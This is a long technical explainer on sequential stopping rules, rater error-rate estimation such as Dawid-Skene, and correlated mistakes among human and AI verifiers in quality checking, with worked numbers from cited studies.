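A plan can be drawn on a grid, with the number of fails across and the number of passes up. An output starts at the bottom-left corner, moves up one step for each pass and right one step for each fail, and stops at the first point marked "accept" or "reject". A fixed plan of four checks forms a triangle, because its stopping points lie on the diagonal where passes and fails add up to four. Removing the checks that cannot change the result turns the triangle into a rectangle. The best plans usually have two edges that climb like staircases away from the corner, which allows more checks in the middle of the grid, where the verdicts conflict, than along the sides, where they agree.

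A plan can mark each point on the grid of passes and fails "accept", "reject" or "ask again". With up to four checks, the grid has 15 points, which allows up to 14 million combinations. The odds that the output is good at a given point, such as three passes and one fail, are the same in any order and under any stopping rule, so we can work out in advance whether accepting or rejecting is better there. That leaves only the choice between stopping and asking again at each point, which gives about 33,000 combinations.

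The most efficient version allows the plan to make some decisions at random, for instance to ask again with probability 0.6. When one deterministic plan is slightly too inaccurate and the next is more accurate than necessary, this lets a plan meet the error limit exactly. It also makes the calculation easier. Every route to a given point has the same probability, so the expected error and the expected number of questions are simple sums over the number of routes that end at each point. Finding the best plan then becomes a linear programme, a standard type of problem that computers solve quickly.

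In one of the paper's examples, 60% of items had the property, and people wrongly said yes 20% of the time and wrongly said no 25% of the time. The error limit was 5%. The best rectangular plan needed about 5.6 questions per item. The best staircase, with a cap of 14 questions, needed about 3.85, nearly a third fewer. Adding coin tosses reduced this by roughly another 0.1. These figures were calculated from assumed error rates, not measured in trials with people.

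The error limit applies to the average over all items. Parameswaran and colleagues give the example of a photograph for a shopping site with ten votes on each side. Stopping there carries a high risk of error, but such ties are rare and settling them would be expensive. For medical tests or defective cars, where a single mistake may be disastrous, they suggest limiting the error at every stopping point. This stricter limit is harder to meet. In the example above, their method for it found no valid plan with a cap of eight or nine, although there were plans that met the average limit.

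The grid works because all raters are interchangeable, so two counts describe everything known about an item. If raters differ, a pass from a careful rater is stronger evidence than a pass from a careless one, and the plan must record which rater gave each verdict. Each rater has then passed the item, failed it or not seen it, which gives up to 59,049 situations with ten raters and about 3.5 billion with twenty. The number of situations also grows quickly when raters answer separate questions. If they check for both factual errors and bad formatting, the plan needs a four-dimensional grid.

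In *Optimal Crowd-Powered Rating and Filtering Algorithms*, Parameswaran, Boyd and colleagues limit the number of cases to consider by tracking only the number of answers so far and the current probability that the item is good, rounded to one of a limited number of values. If the raters fall into a few large groups with known error rates, finer rounding can bring the result as close to the optimum as desired. If raters are treated individually, some loss remains because the two numbers don't show who has already answered. The method can also limit the number of rounds for organisations that can't wait for verdicts one at a time.

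They tested it on homework from a Stanford online course in which about 1,000 students graded each other's work. There were 25,000 submissions, each with about ten grades from 0 to 5. For the same number of grades, the new method cut the error by up to 30% compared with earlier methods. Staff had graded only a set of 250 test submissions, so the "correct" score was an estimate from all the student grades. The 30% therefore measures agreement with the full set of raters rather than with the true scores, as does the result for cancelled checks on street photographs.

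### Choosing who checks next

When raters differ, the organisation can also choose whom to ask, and the best choice may change as verdicts arrive. A lenient rater might never fail a sound output but catch only 40% of defects, while a strict one might catch every defect but fail 40% of sound outputs. At the example's prices, with one check to buy and a 10% chance of a defect, the strict rater lowers the expected cost from 4.5 to 2.0, and the lenient one only to 3.2. If the chance of a defect is 2%, a fail from the strict rater raises it only to about 5%, which is not enough to justify rejection, so the check is wasted. A fail from the lenient rater would prove the output defective, and asking that rater lowers the expected cost from 1.0 to 0.8.

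Li and colleagues built the choice of rater into the recursion. At each step, the program computes the expected future cost of asking each available rater and picks the rater with the lowest. The best rater depends only on the current score and the number of checks left. Wald's test minimises the expected number of checks for both sound and defective outputs, but usually no single plan can do this when there is a choice of raters, because a rater who is good at confirming soundness may be poor at confirming defects.

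An older rule, which the statistician Herman Chernoff published in 1959, always selects the rater who would be most informative if the currently more probable answer were true. It is nearly optimal when a test collects a great many observations. In simulations capped at between 5 and 25 labels, Li and colleagues' method was substantially more accurate for the same number of labels, because it took into account how few labels remained.

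They also tested the method on two sets of stored answers from real workers. In the first, ten workers judged each of 800 sentence pairs, saying whether one sentence followed from the other. In the second, 39 workers each looked at 108 photographs of birds and said which of two species each photograph showed. Experts had supplied the true answers.

| | Sentence pairs | Bird photographs |
|---|---|---|
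| Answers available | 8,000 | 4,212 |
| Accuracy with all of them | 92.9% | 89.1% |
| Answers the method used | 3,438 | 1,253 |
| Its accuracy | 92.1% | 85.7% |
| Accuracy of the best rival method with the same budget | 86.9% | 74.6% |

The researchers compared the new method with rules for choosing the next worker that don't include a stopping rule, so they used the new method's stopping times, or the average of those times, for these rules.

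Most of the answers in these totals went to estimating how reliable each worker was. For this, the method used every available answer on the first quarter of the items, which took 2,000 of the 3,438 answers on sentence pairs and 1,053 of the 1,253 on birds. It needed only about two and a half answers for each remaining item. An organisation with a long stream of similar work would spread the initial expense over many outputs and save more than the table suggests. If it changed its raters after checking a hundred outputs, it would spend most of its money on learning about them. For the birds, extra answers beyond a certain point did not improve accuracy. Lowering the assumed price of an answer raised the total from 1,392 to 1,672, while accuracy went from 87.5% to 87.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

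### When nobody knows how accurate the raters are

Wald's test needs a likelihood ratio for each verdict, which is calculated from the raters' error rates. A coordinator who doesn't know those rates may collect verdicts until they seem to agree, but apparent agreement often arises by chance when the coordinator checks for it after every verdict.

If a coordinator checks for consensus after every verdict, using a threshold designed for a single check, a false consensus becomes more likely because each check is another chance for error. Suppose raters are evenly divided on an output, so that each verdict is like a coin toss. The coordinator declares a consensus when coin tosses would produce a split at least as lopsided less than 5% of the time, as with splits of 6 to 0, 9 to 1 and 15 to 5. If the coordinator checks once, after 20 verdicts, the chance of a false consensus is 4.1%. If the coordinator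 checks after each verdict and stops at the first split that qualifies, the chance within 20 verdicts is 10.7%. With no limit on the number of verdicts, a false consensus is certain to appear eventually.

Wald's test also involves looking at the results after every verdict, but its boundary allows for these repeated looks. However many verdicts arrive, at most one defective output in 19 will ever reach a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of soundness. The coordinator's 5% applies to a single look at a fixed number of verdicts. The likelihood ratio compares two definite possibilities with known error rates.

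Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, propose a stopping rule for this situation. After t answers to a question with two options, stop and choose the leading answer if

lead ≥ C√t − εt

The lead is the difference between the two vote counts. The rule uses a square root because the lead that chance alone produces grows in proportion to √t. A larger C makes the rule stricter, so it needs more answers. The last term, with ε, gradually lowers the required lead. For example, with C = 2 and ε = 0.25, three unanimous answers are enough to stop. The required lead then rises to 4 at 16 answers and falls back to zero at 64, so the process always ends. Like the boundaries that close in near a cap, this decline limits how many answers the rule collects on a question that splits the raters almost evenly.

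To correct for repeated looking, the theoretical version of the rule lets C grow slowly with the logarithm of the number of answers. The chance of being misled at answer t shrinks in proportion to δ/t², where δ is a small number chosen in advance. Because the sum of 1/t² over all t is about 1.6, the total chance of ever being misled stays in proportion to δ, even with unlimited looking. This guarantee holds for questions where the probabilities of the two answers differ by at least ε. In practice, Abraham and colleagues recommend choosing C and ε by trial on typical work, which is cheaper but gives up the guarantee.

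The number of answers needed depends mostly on that gap. The 2013 paper by Abraham and colleagues shows that any reliable rule needs a number of answers roughly proportional to 1/gap². If raters are right 60% of the time and wrong 40%, the gap is 0.2. If they are right 80% of the time, the gap is 0.6, and the rule needs about a ninth as many answers. The better raters are therefore worth up to nine times the fee per answer. When nobody knows which group of raters is better, the paper's method tries each group and gradually sends more questions to the one whose answers favor one option most clearly relative to their cost. If only one group does better than guessing, asking the groups in turn can multiply the cost by nearly the number of groups.

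The number of checks should depend on the question. The 2014 paper analysed records from Microsoft's internal labelling platform, covering about 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers to 2,700 questions. Workers agreed almost unanimously on some questions, split almost evenly on others, and fell between the two on the rest. Their skill mattered mostly on the hard questions. The worst ninth of workers had an error rate four percentage points higher than the best ninth on the easiest ninth of questions, and 50 points higher on the hardest ninth.

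A refined rule changes the raters' weights as answers come in. All raters start with equal weight, and after each answer the weight of good raters rises by, say, 10%, while that of poor raters falls by 10%. By the eleventh answer, a good rater counts for 2.6 votes and a poor one for 0.35. The rule therefore relies more on good raters for questions that are still open after many answers, which are probably hard. In simulations based on the Microsoft data, these changing weights did better than fixed weights, and fixed weights did better than no weights. Results varied little for changes between 5% and 20% per answer.

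On the same 800 sentence pairs that Li and colleagues used, the unweighted rule had an error rate of about 11% with an average of six answers per pair. A simple majority needed all ten answers to match that. Li and colleagues' method had an error rate of about 8% with an average of 4.3 answers per pair, including those used for calibration. Much of that advantage comes from estimating each worker's quality rather than from better decisions about when to stop, since weighting all ten answers by estimated worker quality alone lowers the error rate to about 7%.

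Stopping rules of this kind cannot correct an error that most raters make, whatever the choice of C, because Abraham and colleagues define the correct answer as the one raters give most often. With the raters described earlier, who pass 60% of defective outputs, waiting for a larger lead therefore lets more defects through, just as a larger majority did. Stopping at a lead of two votes would accept 69% of the defects, and waiting for a lead of four would accept 84%.

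## Finding out how often raters are wrong

Pass thresholds and stopping rules can make up for raters who miss many defects, but only if somebody knows how many they miss. The most direct way to find out is to give raters outputs that an expert has already confirmed as defective or sound, and count the raters' mistakes on each kind separately.

### Outputs with known answers

The binomial distribution gives the size of the test. In 95 tests out of 100, the measured rate will lie within a margin m of the true rate a if the number of defective outputs in the test is at least

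n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / m²

Measuring a false accept rate of 0.30 to within 0.05 therefore takes 323 defective outputs. Halving the margin to 0.025 takes four times as many. Measuring a false reject rate of 0.10 to within 0.05 takes only 139 sound outputs, which are plentiful. Finding enough defective outputs takes more work. At a 10% defect rate, an expert has to check about 3,230 random outputs to find 323 defective ones, and at 1% about 32,300. *FACTWASH* (2026), which tested an automatic filter on what AI systems write into their own memory, ran into this limit and concluded that where a failure is rare, "catching it cannot even be measured".

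Reliable answers are expensive too. *MathDebugger* (2025), a collection of mathematical questions and answers with the errors marked, took 30 graduate students and 10 reviewers two months and cost about $50,000. Two reviewers checked every label, and the researchers discarded the work of anyone whose accuracy fell below 90%.

Such care is necessary because a small error by the expert can distort the measured rate a great deal. Suppose the expert catches every defect but also fails 2% of sound outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the expert then labels 118 as defective, 18 of them wrongly. The rater passes 30 of the real defects and about 16 of the other 18, so a true false accept rate of 30% looks like 39%. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, a review of such methods in medicine, give the general warning that treating a fallible reference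 as perfect makes the tested observer look worse. (If the expert and the rater tend to make the same mistakes, the bias can go the other way.)

One way to save money is to fill the test with outputs that are likely to be defective. In *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026), the researcher judged 500 machine translations of Pali texts, chosen so that errors would be common, and found errors in 190. A panel of AI judges flagged 97.4% of these, and 64.5% of all the translations it flagged had errors. The panel may catch the same share of errors in ordinary work if the errors in the test are typical. But if only 10% of translations had errors, about a quarter of the flagged translations would be defective.

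### Why planted defects flatter the raters

An organisation can also make defective outputs by inserting mistakes into sound ones. It then needs 323 outputs instead of 3,230, and it knows exactly what is wrong with each. But whoever inserts the mistakes also decides how hard they are to find.

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to check the scores that an AI judge had given to teaching videos. The researchers had replaced some scores with wrong ones. The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, so their false accept rate was 56% and their false reject rate was 10%. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off. A test with only four-point errors would have made the same people look more accurate. Each person saw only 26 planted errors, so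 an individual catch rate of 44% has a margin of error of about 19 points either way.

Dong and colleagues left out 8 of their 34 altered scores, either because the experts disagreed on the right score or because spotting the error required knowledge that the video did not supply. Leaving these out is reasonable for a fair test, but natural errors are not screened this way. One of the videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they first watched it. One expert said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

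Planted errors may also show signs of having been planted. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. Human raters examined 50 of these contradictions and found that 34% did not fit the neighbouring sentences. All the AI reviewing systems in the study did worse on real mistakes than on the planted ones.

Some natural defects are hard to imitate because nothing in the output looks wrong. Venkat and Anjali (2026) illustrate this in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* with a database query that counts the sites in one state where a chemical is stored. The query returns 2 instead of 213 because the organisation stopped filling in the location column years ago, and the state now appears only in the site codes. Omissions cause a similar problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that in legal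 drafting, a reviewer can look up a fabricated citation but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

Raters may also try harder on questions they recognise as tests. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, studied known-answer questions as a way of deciding who earns a bonus. Their theory implies that such questions should have very certain answers and should resemble ordinary ones. It is hard to meet both requirements, because the outputs whose status is most certain are often the easiest to judge. Even well-disguised tests may overstate raters' accuracy if half the test outputs are defective but few ordinary ones are, since attention tends to fall when defects are rare.

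Planted defects are therefore best for comparing raters or noticing that one has become worse. The false accept rate used in a stopping rule should come from natural defects where possible. Otherwise, it is safer to treat the rate measured on planted defects as a lower limit.

### Learning the rates from the verdicts themselves

If several raters check the same outputs, comparing their verdicts gives information about their error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed what is now the standard method. They designed it for medical records and tried it on five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. Their model assumes that each output has a hidden true status, each rater has their own error rates, and the raters err independently. The expectation-maximisation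 (EM) algorithm alternates between calculating the error rates as if the true answers were known and calculating the probable answers as if the error rates were known.

Suppose raters A, B and C have all checked the same 20 outputs:

| Verdicts | Outputs | Majority | Chance of a defect after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three pass | 8 | sound | 0.6% |
| Only C fails | 4 | sound | 3% |
| Only A fails (1) or only B fails (1) | 2 | sound | 30% |
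| C fails together with A (1) or B (1) | 2 | defective | 68% |
| A and B fail, C passes | 2 | defective | 96% |
| All three fail | 2 | defective | 99% |

We start by treating the majority vote as correct, which makes 14 outputs sound and 6 defective. A and B each failed 1 of the 14 sound outputs and passed 1 of the 6 defective ones, while C failed 4 and passed 2. These counts give the first estimates of the error rates.

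Bayes' rule then gives each output a new probability. The odds of soundness start at 14 to 6. A pass from A or B multiplies them by (13/14)/(1/6), or 5.6, and a fail divides them by 11.7. C's verdicts count for less, with a pass multiplying the odds by 2.1 and a fail dividing them by 2.3. For the output that only A failed, the odds are 14/6 ÷ 11.7 × 5.6 × 2.1, or 2.4 to 1, which leaves a 30% chance of a defect. (The version of the algorithm in *SkillAggregation* (2024) leaves out the starting odds, which amounts to assuming that half of all outputs are defective. It would put this output at 49%.)

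The next round recalculates the error rates with these probabilities, counting that output as 0.3 of a defective one and 0.7 of a sound one. C's false accept rate rises from 33% to 43%, and A's from 17% to 19%. The algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure", repeats these rounds until the numbers stop changing, and that can take a long time.

In this table, the rounds move slowly towards an answer very different from the majority's. In the best fit, the defect rate is 45%, A and B never fail a sound output but miss a third of the defects, and C misses half of them. These values reproduce all the counts exactly, but that is no evidence that they are right. The model has seven unknowns (two error rates for each rater and the defect rate), and the eight possible patterns of verdicts provide seven independent counts, so an exact fit is often possible. With only 20 outputs, the model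 is also fitting much that is due to chance.

### What the verdicts can and cannot reveal

Walter and Irwig use this count of unknowns to show how many raters the method needs. Two raters leave five unknowns and only three independent counts, so many combinations of error rates fit equally well. Three raters are just enough. Four raters give nine unknowns and fifteen counts, so six counts are left to test whether the model fits. Two raters can be enough if they check two streams of work with different defect rates and each rater's error rates are the same in both.

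Three raters are enough because comparing how often each pair agrees shows who is reliable. If A and B agree with each other much more than either agrees with C, the simplest explanation is that C judges badly. To measure this, all the raters have to check the same outputs. Plans that stop early leave some verdicts missing, and Walter and Irwig consider sequential designs generally inadequate for measuring error rates. An organisation should therefore collect complete sets of verdicts for a while before it adopts a plan that stops early.

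Even a complete table fits a second, reversed solution equally well, in which every "sound" output is defective and the raters are usually wrong. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) starts the algorithm from the majority vote, which steers it away from the reversed solution on the assumption that most raters are right. Known answers for some of the outputs are a better safeguard. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) started the algorithm from 400 human labels. It had only two raters, both AI classifiers, so the final estimates must have depended heavily on those labels and on the study's built-in assumption that the classifiers were fairly accurate.

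Walter and Irwig also show how much less precise estimates of readers' error rates are when the true answers are unknown. Three readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 asbestos workers for thickening of the lining of the lungs. The model estimated that 5.4% of the men had it and that the readers missed 24%, 36% and 25% of the cases. Comparing each reader with the majority would have given lower figures of 15%, 25% and 16%, because a reader who misses a case also makes the majority more likely to miss it. The standard error of the first reader's 24% was 11 percentage points. It would have been about 4 points if the researchers had known which men (roughly 91) had the condition.

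The estimates go badly wrong when raters share mistakes. Suppose three raters with the example's error rates always make the same mistakes. They will all pass the same 84% of outputs and fail the other 16%. The model will then estimate that 16% of outputs are defective and that the raters make no mistakes, when in fact 10% are defective and the raters miss 30% of them. If the raters share only some mistakes, the estimated error rates are too low by a smaller amount, and an independent rater may look worse than the others for disagreeing with them. Walter and Irwig note that this may have happened with the X-rays, where the second reader looked worse than the other two, possibly because those two made the same mistakes.

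*HALLMARK* (2026) reports a case of this with three language models that judged whether citations were real. Their majority vote was right on 97.5% of 80 fabricated citations. It was right on only 32.7% of 52 real papers that an earlier version of the benchmark had wrongly marked as fabricated, so it would have confirmed most of those errors.

Statisticians have looked for weaker assumptions. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) allows raters to share sources of error, such as the length of a text, if the analyst has recorded them. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) allows the errors to depend on each other in any way, but the verdicts then yield only a range of possible answers. *JABER* (2026), a method for labelling by people and AI together, keeps updating the probability that agreement reflects shared bias instead of a correct label.

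*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) treats measuring raters' errors as grading an exam without an answer key. Before anyone sees the answers to a two-choice exam with 1,000 questions, there are about 168 million possible combinations of the answer key's totals and one candidate's scores. Once we know how often the candidate gave each answer, about 250,000 remain. We can therefore use logic to rule out impossible estimates, but we need the key to show that an estimate is correct. In practice, this means having an expert check at least some outputs on which all the raters agreed.

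### The damage from a wrong rate

Suppose an organisation believes its raters pass 30% of defective outputs when they really pass 45%. Each pass then multiplies the odds that an output is sound by 2 instead of 3. After three passes the odds are 9 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 to 1, so the chance of a defect is 1.4%, more than three times the 0.4% the organisation expects.

The wrong rate also leads to the wrong plan. If raters pass 45% of defective outputs, the best fixed plan uses five checks and requires four passes, instead of three passes out of four:

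| Assumed false accept rate | Plan | Cost per output if the true rate is 30% | Cost per output if it is 45% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Three passes out of four | 1.45 | 2.24 |
| 45% | Four passes out of five | 1.52 | 2.02 |

Most of the increase from 1.45 to 2.24 comes from having worse raters, which no estimate can change. Only 0.22 per output is avoidable, which limits how much a precise measurement is worth. If an expert verdict costs 2, ten times as much as an ordinary check, then getting verdicts on 3,230 random outputs costs 6,460. Even if the error rate turns out to be the higher one, the savings cover that cost only after about 29,000 outputs. With 323 planted defects, it would take about 2,900.

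The false reject rate matters most when an organisation uses the verdicts to estimate its defect rate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, apply a standard correction to AI judges which works equally well for people. If q is the share of outputs that raters pass, then

defect rate = (1 − r − q) / (1 − r − a)

In the example q is 0.84, which gives the correct 10%. The formula gives 13% if a is wrongly set at 0.45, and 1.8% if r is wrongly set at 0.15 instead of 0.10. The error in r matters more because most outputs are sound, so a small change in r accounts for many fails. For estimating the defect rate, Choi and colleagues' formula for dividing a calibration budget would put nearly six sound outputs in the test for each defective one. An organisation that wants only the defect rate should usually skip the raters and have an expert judge a random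 sample. In the example this takes about a third as many expert verdicts for the same precision. Choi and colleagues' main experiment covered 56 pairings of AI judge and model, and calibrating the judge needed fewer human labels than judging a random sample in only 6 of them.

### Cautious rates and new raters

A simple protection is to plan for the unfavourable end of the interval. If a rater passes 12 out of 40 known defective outputs, the measured rate is 30%, but a 95% interval runs from about 18% to 45%. As the table shows, planning for 45% costs an extra 0.07 per output if the true rate is 30%, while planning for 30% costs an extra 0.22 if the true rate is 45%. Planning for 45% is therefore better unless 30% is at least three times as likely. Using the worst value for every input would be too cautious, because they are unlikely to all be that bad together.

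New raters need a different treatment because they have so few verdicts. A rater who catches all of the first four known defects has a measured false accept rate of zero. Taken literally, this would make a single pass from that rater proof that an output is sound. A Bayesian prior avoids this by starting from what is known about other raters. If experienced raters pass about 30% of defects, the organisation can treat a new rater as having already seen 20 defective outputs and passed 6:

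estimated false accept rate = (6 + defects passed) / (20 + defects seen)

After four catches the estimate is 6/24, or 25%. A rater who has passed 10 out of 100 defects gets an estimate of 13%, much closer to their own record. The weight of 20 should depend on how much raters differ, and should be smaller if they differ widely. *The Extended Dawid-Skene Model* (2019) adds priors of this kind to the EM algorithm to reduce overfitting. In the table of 20 outputs, such priors would keep A and B's false reject rates from falling to zero.

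### When to measure again

Error rates depend on both the raters and the AI system, so rates measured on one system may not hold for a new one. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), people without special training judged whether images that might serve as legal evidence were real. They recognised 93% of the synthetic images from Qwen-Image-Plus but only 48.5% of those from Gemini-3-Pro. If a forger switched from the first generator to the second, the same raters' false accept rate would rise from 7% to 51.5%. The rates also varied with the type of evidence. People wrongly rejected 51.3% of real receipts, so an average over all types would have misled anyone who checks mainly receipts.

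A change of AI system, task or instructions is therefore a reason to measure again at once. Some changes are harder to notice, such as raters becoming tired or users starting to ask for different things. The defect rate is the easiest number to keep current, because every new verdict helps to estimate it. Li and colleagues estimate it from the whole stream of outputs and prove that the average loss approaches the lowest possible value as that estimate improves, if the error rates assumed for the raters are correct.

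To measure the false accept rate, an expert has to recheck some of the outputs that raters passed. Many organisations recheck only failed outputs, which can reveal false rejects but never false accepts. In the example, only 1 in 28 passed outputs is defective, so the expert has to recheck many to find a few false accepts. An organisation can detect a rise in the rate faster by hiding known defects among the outputs that raters check. To have an 80% chance of noticing that a rater's false accept rate has risen from 30% to 45%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it needs that rater's verdicts on about 77 hidden defects. If one check in twenty is a hidden defect, that takes about 1,540 checks, or six weeks for someone who does 50 each working day.

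## When raters make the same mistakes

When two raters each pass 30% of defective outputs, 9% get past both if their mistakes are unrelated, and 30% if they always make the same mistakes. Real pairs usually fall somewhere in between, so a plan that assumes unrelated mistakes will usually underestimate how many defective outputs get past both raters.

### Why mistakes coincide

Raters can copy each other's mistakes, for instance when the second one sees the first one's verdict. They can also make the same mistake independently. If raters check summaries of contracts but see only the first ten pages of each contract, they will all miss an invented clause attributed to page 40. They can also share a mistake because their training never mentioned fabricated citations, or because a deadline left nobody time to redo a calculation. Keeping raters apart prevents copying but doesn't remove these shared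 sources of error. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) describes older jury models of both kinds. In some, jurors follow an opinion leader, and in others they all depend on the same court evidence.

The error correlation, ρ, measures how strongly two raters' mistakes go together. For defective outputs and raters with the same false accept rate a, it is

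ρ = [P(both pass) − a²] / [a(1 − a)]

With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, 15.3% of defects get past both raters instead of 9%. The correlation ρ differs from how often the raters agree. Two careful people agree on most outputs because both are usually right, which is no sign of a shared weakness. The correlation therefore has to be calculated separately for defective and sound outputs, and it may differ between them.

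### The effective number of checks

Survey statisticians have long had a formula for what correlated answers are worth. Suppose n verdicts each have variance v and every pair has correlation ρ. Their average has variance v × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, while the average of m independent verdicts has variance v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives

effective number of checks = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

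At ρ = 0.3, five checks are worth 2.3 independent ones and ten are worth 2.7. The number of independent checks approaches 1/ρ as n grows, so no number of checks at this ρ is worth more than 3.3. At ρ = 0.1, five checks are worth 3.6 and the limit is 10. At the example's price of 0.2 per check, five checks with ρ = 0.3 cost 0.44 per effective check, more than twice the original price.

The formula describes the spread of an average, which is the right quantity for estimating, say, what share of readers find an output too blunt. But someone who must accept or reject an output wants to know the chance of a wrong decision. The effective number doesn't determine that chance because, as Kaniovski explains, individual error rates and pairwise correlations don't fully determine how the mistakes of three or more people combine.

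Even with three raters, the correlation between each pair doesn't determine how many defects a majority vote accepts. Suppose each rater passes 30% of defects and ρ = 0.3 for every pair, so that the three checks are worth 1.9 independent ones. A majority vote accepts 15.3% of defects if the third rater misses every defect that the other two both miss, but 44.7% if the third rater nearly always catches those defects. With independent raters it would accept 21.6%, so correlation can sometimes reduce the number of defects a majority accepts.

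Kaniovski works out two ways of filling the gap. The first assumes no dependence beyond that between pairs. A majority of three then accepts 29.2% of defects, and a majority of five accepts 32.2%, so five raters do worse than one. The rate falls again once the group is large enough. The second keeps the verdict counts as close as possible to those of independent raters. With this method, the correlation has no effect on a majority of three, which still accepts 21.6%.

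Condorcet's conclusion that larger groups do better can still hold when votes are somewhat correlated. According to Kaniovski's summary, Krishna Ladha found in 1992 that the jury theorem holds if the average correlation is below a limit, which falls as the group grows. *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) shows for a wider class of voting rules that very large groups converge on the truth if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. An organisation that keeps hiring raters from the same training course doesn't meet that condition, because each new rater is as correlated with the others as the last one was.

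### The defects that survive

The easiest rule to analyze accepts an output only if it passes every check, and *Odds Law* builds its theory of verification on this rule. If raters' mistakes are independent, five passes in the running example raise the odds that an output is good from 9:1 to 2,187:1, so fewer than one in a thousand accepted outputs is defective.

That paper left partly correlated checks as an open problem, which *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) addresses. Its theory was written for AI verifiers, but the mathematics doesn't depend on who does the checking. The theory assumes that the false accept rate depends on the defect as well as the rater. For example, 5% of raters may miss a wrong total in a table, and 80% may miss a subtle gap in an argument. The theory treats raters' mistakes on any given defect as independent, but their mistakes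 across many defects are correlated because they all do badly on the same ones.

If half of 100 defects each have a 10% chance of getting past a rater and the other half have a 50% chance, the average is still 30%. The first rater misses 5 of the easy defects and 25 of the hard ones. Each check catches a larger share of the easy defects than of the hard ones, so each later rater misses a larger share of what is left. The second rater misses 13 of the remaining 30, or 43%, and the third misses 48% of those 13. After one, two and three checks, 30, 13 and 6.3 defects remain, compared with 30, 9 and 2.7 if the raters' mistakes were independent.

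In general, a defect that passes with probability α gets k passes out of k with probability α^k. Averaging this over all defects gives the share that survive:

share of defects with k passes = average of α^k

odds of soundness after k passes = prior odds × (1 − r)^k / (average of α^k)

If α is the same for every defect, the average of α^k is a^k, as in the independent case. If α varies, the average is larger than a^k for every k above 1. Han proves that each further pass is then weaker evidence that the output is sound than the one before, as long as the pass rate of sound outputs is fixed.

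To get numbers, we need a shape for the variation. Han mostly uses the beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The chance that a defect passes the next check, given that it has already passed j, is then

[a(1 − ρ) + jρ] / [1 − ρ + jρ]

With a = 0.3 and ρ = 0.3, this chance is 30% at the first check, 51% at the second, 62% at the third, 69% at the fourth and 74% at the fifth. Multiplying the first three gives 9.5%, so 9.5% of defects collect three passes, compared with 2.7% under independence. Sound outputs collect three passes 72.9% of the time. In the running example, the chance of a defect after three passes is therefore 1.4%, not 0.4%. (If the false reject rate varies between sound outputs in the same way, it is 1.3%.)

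Han's own table uses a harsher setting, in which half of the answers are wrong and the verifier never rejects a correct one:

| Required passes | Wrong answers among those accepted, if mistakes are independent | With ρ = 0.3 | Independence understates failure by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% | – |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% | 1.6 times |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% | 3.3 times |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% | 20 times |
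| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% | about 3,000 times |

The first row is the same in both columns because a single check has no other check to correlate with. An organisation that tests its raters one at a time will therefore not notice the error, which appears only when it multiplies the results together. When raters make the same mistakes and many passes are already required, doubling that number cuts the share of wrong answers by a factor of about three, a reduction that one extra pass would achieve if the mistakes were independent.

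Shared mistakes also change how much the best number of checks grows when the stakes rise. If a correct answer becomes 100 times as valuable relative to the price of a check, the best number rises by about four checks under the formula for independent mistakes, but becomes about six times as large under Han's formula.

The model is deliberately simple, reducing everything raters share to one number per defect and treating the raters as interchangeable. Han tested it only on simulated data, which can show that the formulas and estimates work when the assumptions are true, but not how often the assumptions are true.

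### Defects that always pass

A blind spot is the extreme case, a kind of defect that every rater in the pool misses. Suppose 10% of defects are blind spots and each rater misses the rest 22% of the time (exactly two ninths, which keeps the average miss rate at 30%). Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are sound, 90 have ordinary defects and 10 have blind-spot defects.

| Required passes | Sound outputs accepted | Defective outputs accepted | Defect share among accepted outputs | Defect share if mistakes were independent |
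|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 810 | 30.0 | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| 2 | 729 | 14.4 | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 656 | 11.0 | 1.65% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 590 | 10.2 | 1.70% | 0.14% |
| 5 | 531 | 10.0 | 1.86% | 0.05% |

Requiring more than three passes raises the share of defects among accepted outputs. By the fourth check, nearly all the remaining defects are blind spots, so 93% of them pass, while only 90% of the remaining sound outputs do. Each further check rejects another tenth of the sound outputs and almost none of the defective ones. The number of defective outputs accepted never rises, but with 22 required passes their share would be back above the 10% found in unchecked work.

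If raters never rejected sound work, the defect share would keep falling with more passes, but never below 1.1%. Together, the passes can multiply the odds by at most 1 divided by the blind-spot share, a limit Han calls the ceiling. Here the ceiling is 10, little more than the factor of 9 that two independent passes provide.

The effective number of checks does not capture these effects. The correlation in this example is 0.26, which makes five checks equivalent to 2.5 independent ones. Raising the likelihood ratio of 3 to that power gives an estimated defect share of 0.7% after five passes, but the true share is 1.86%. In the beta example, the same shortcut happens to be almost exactly right.

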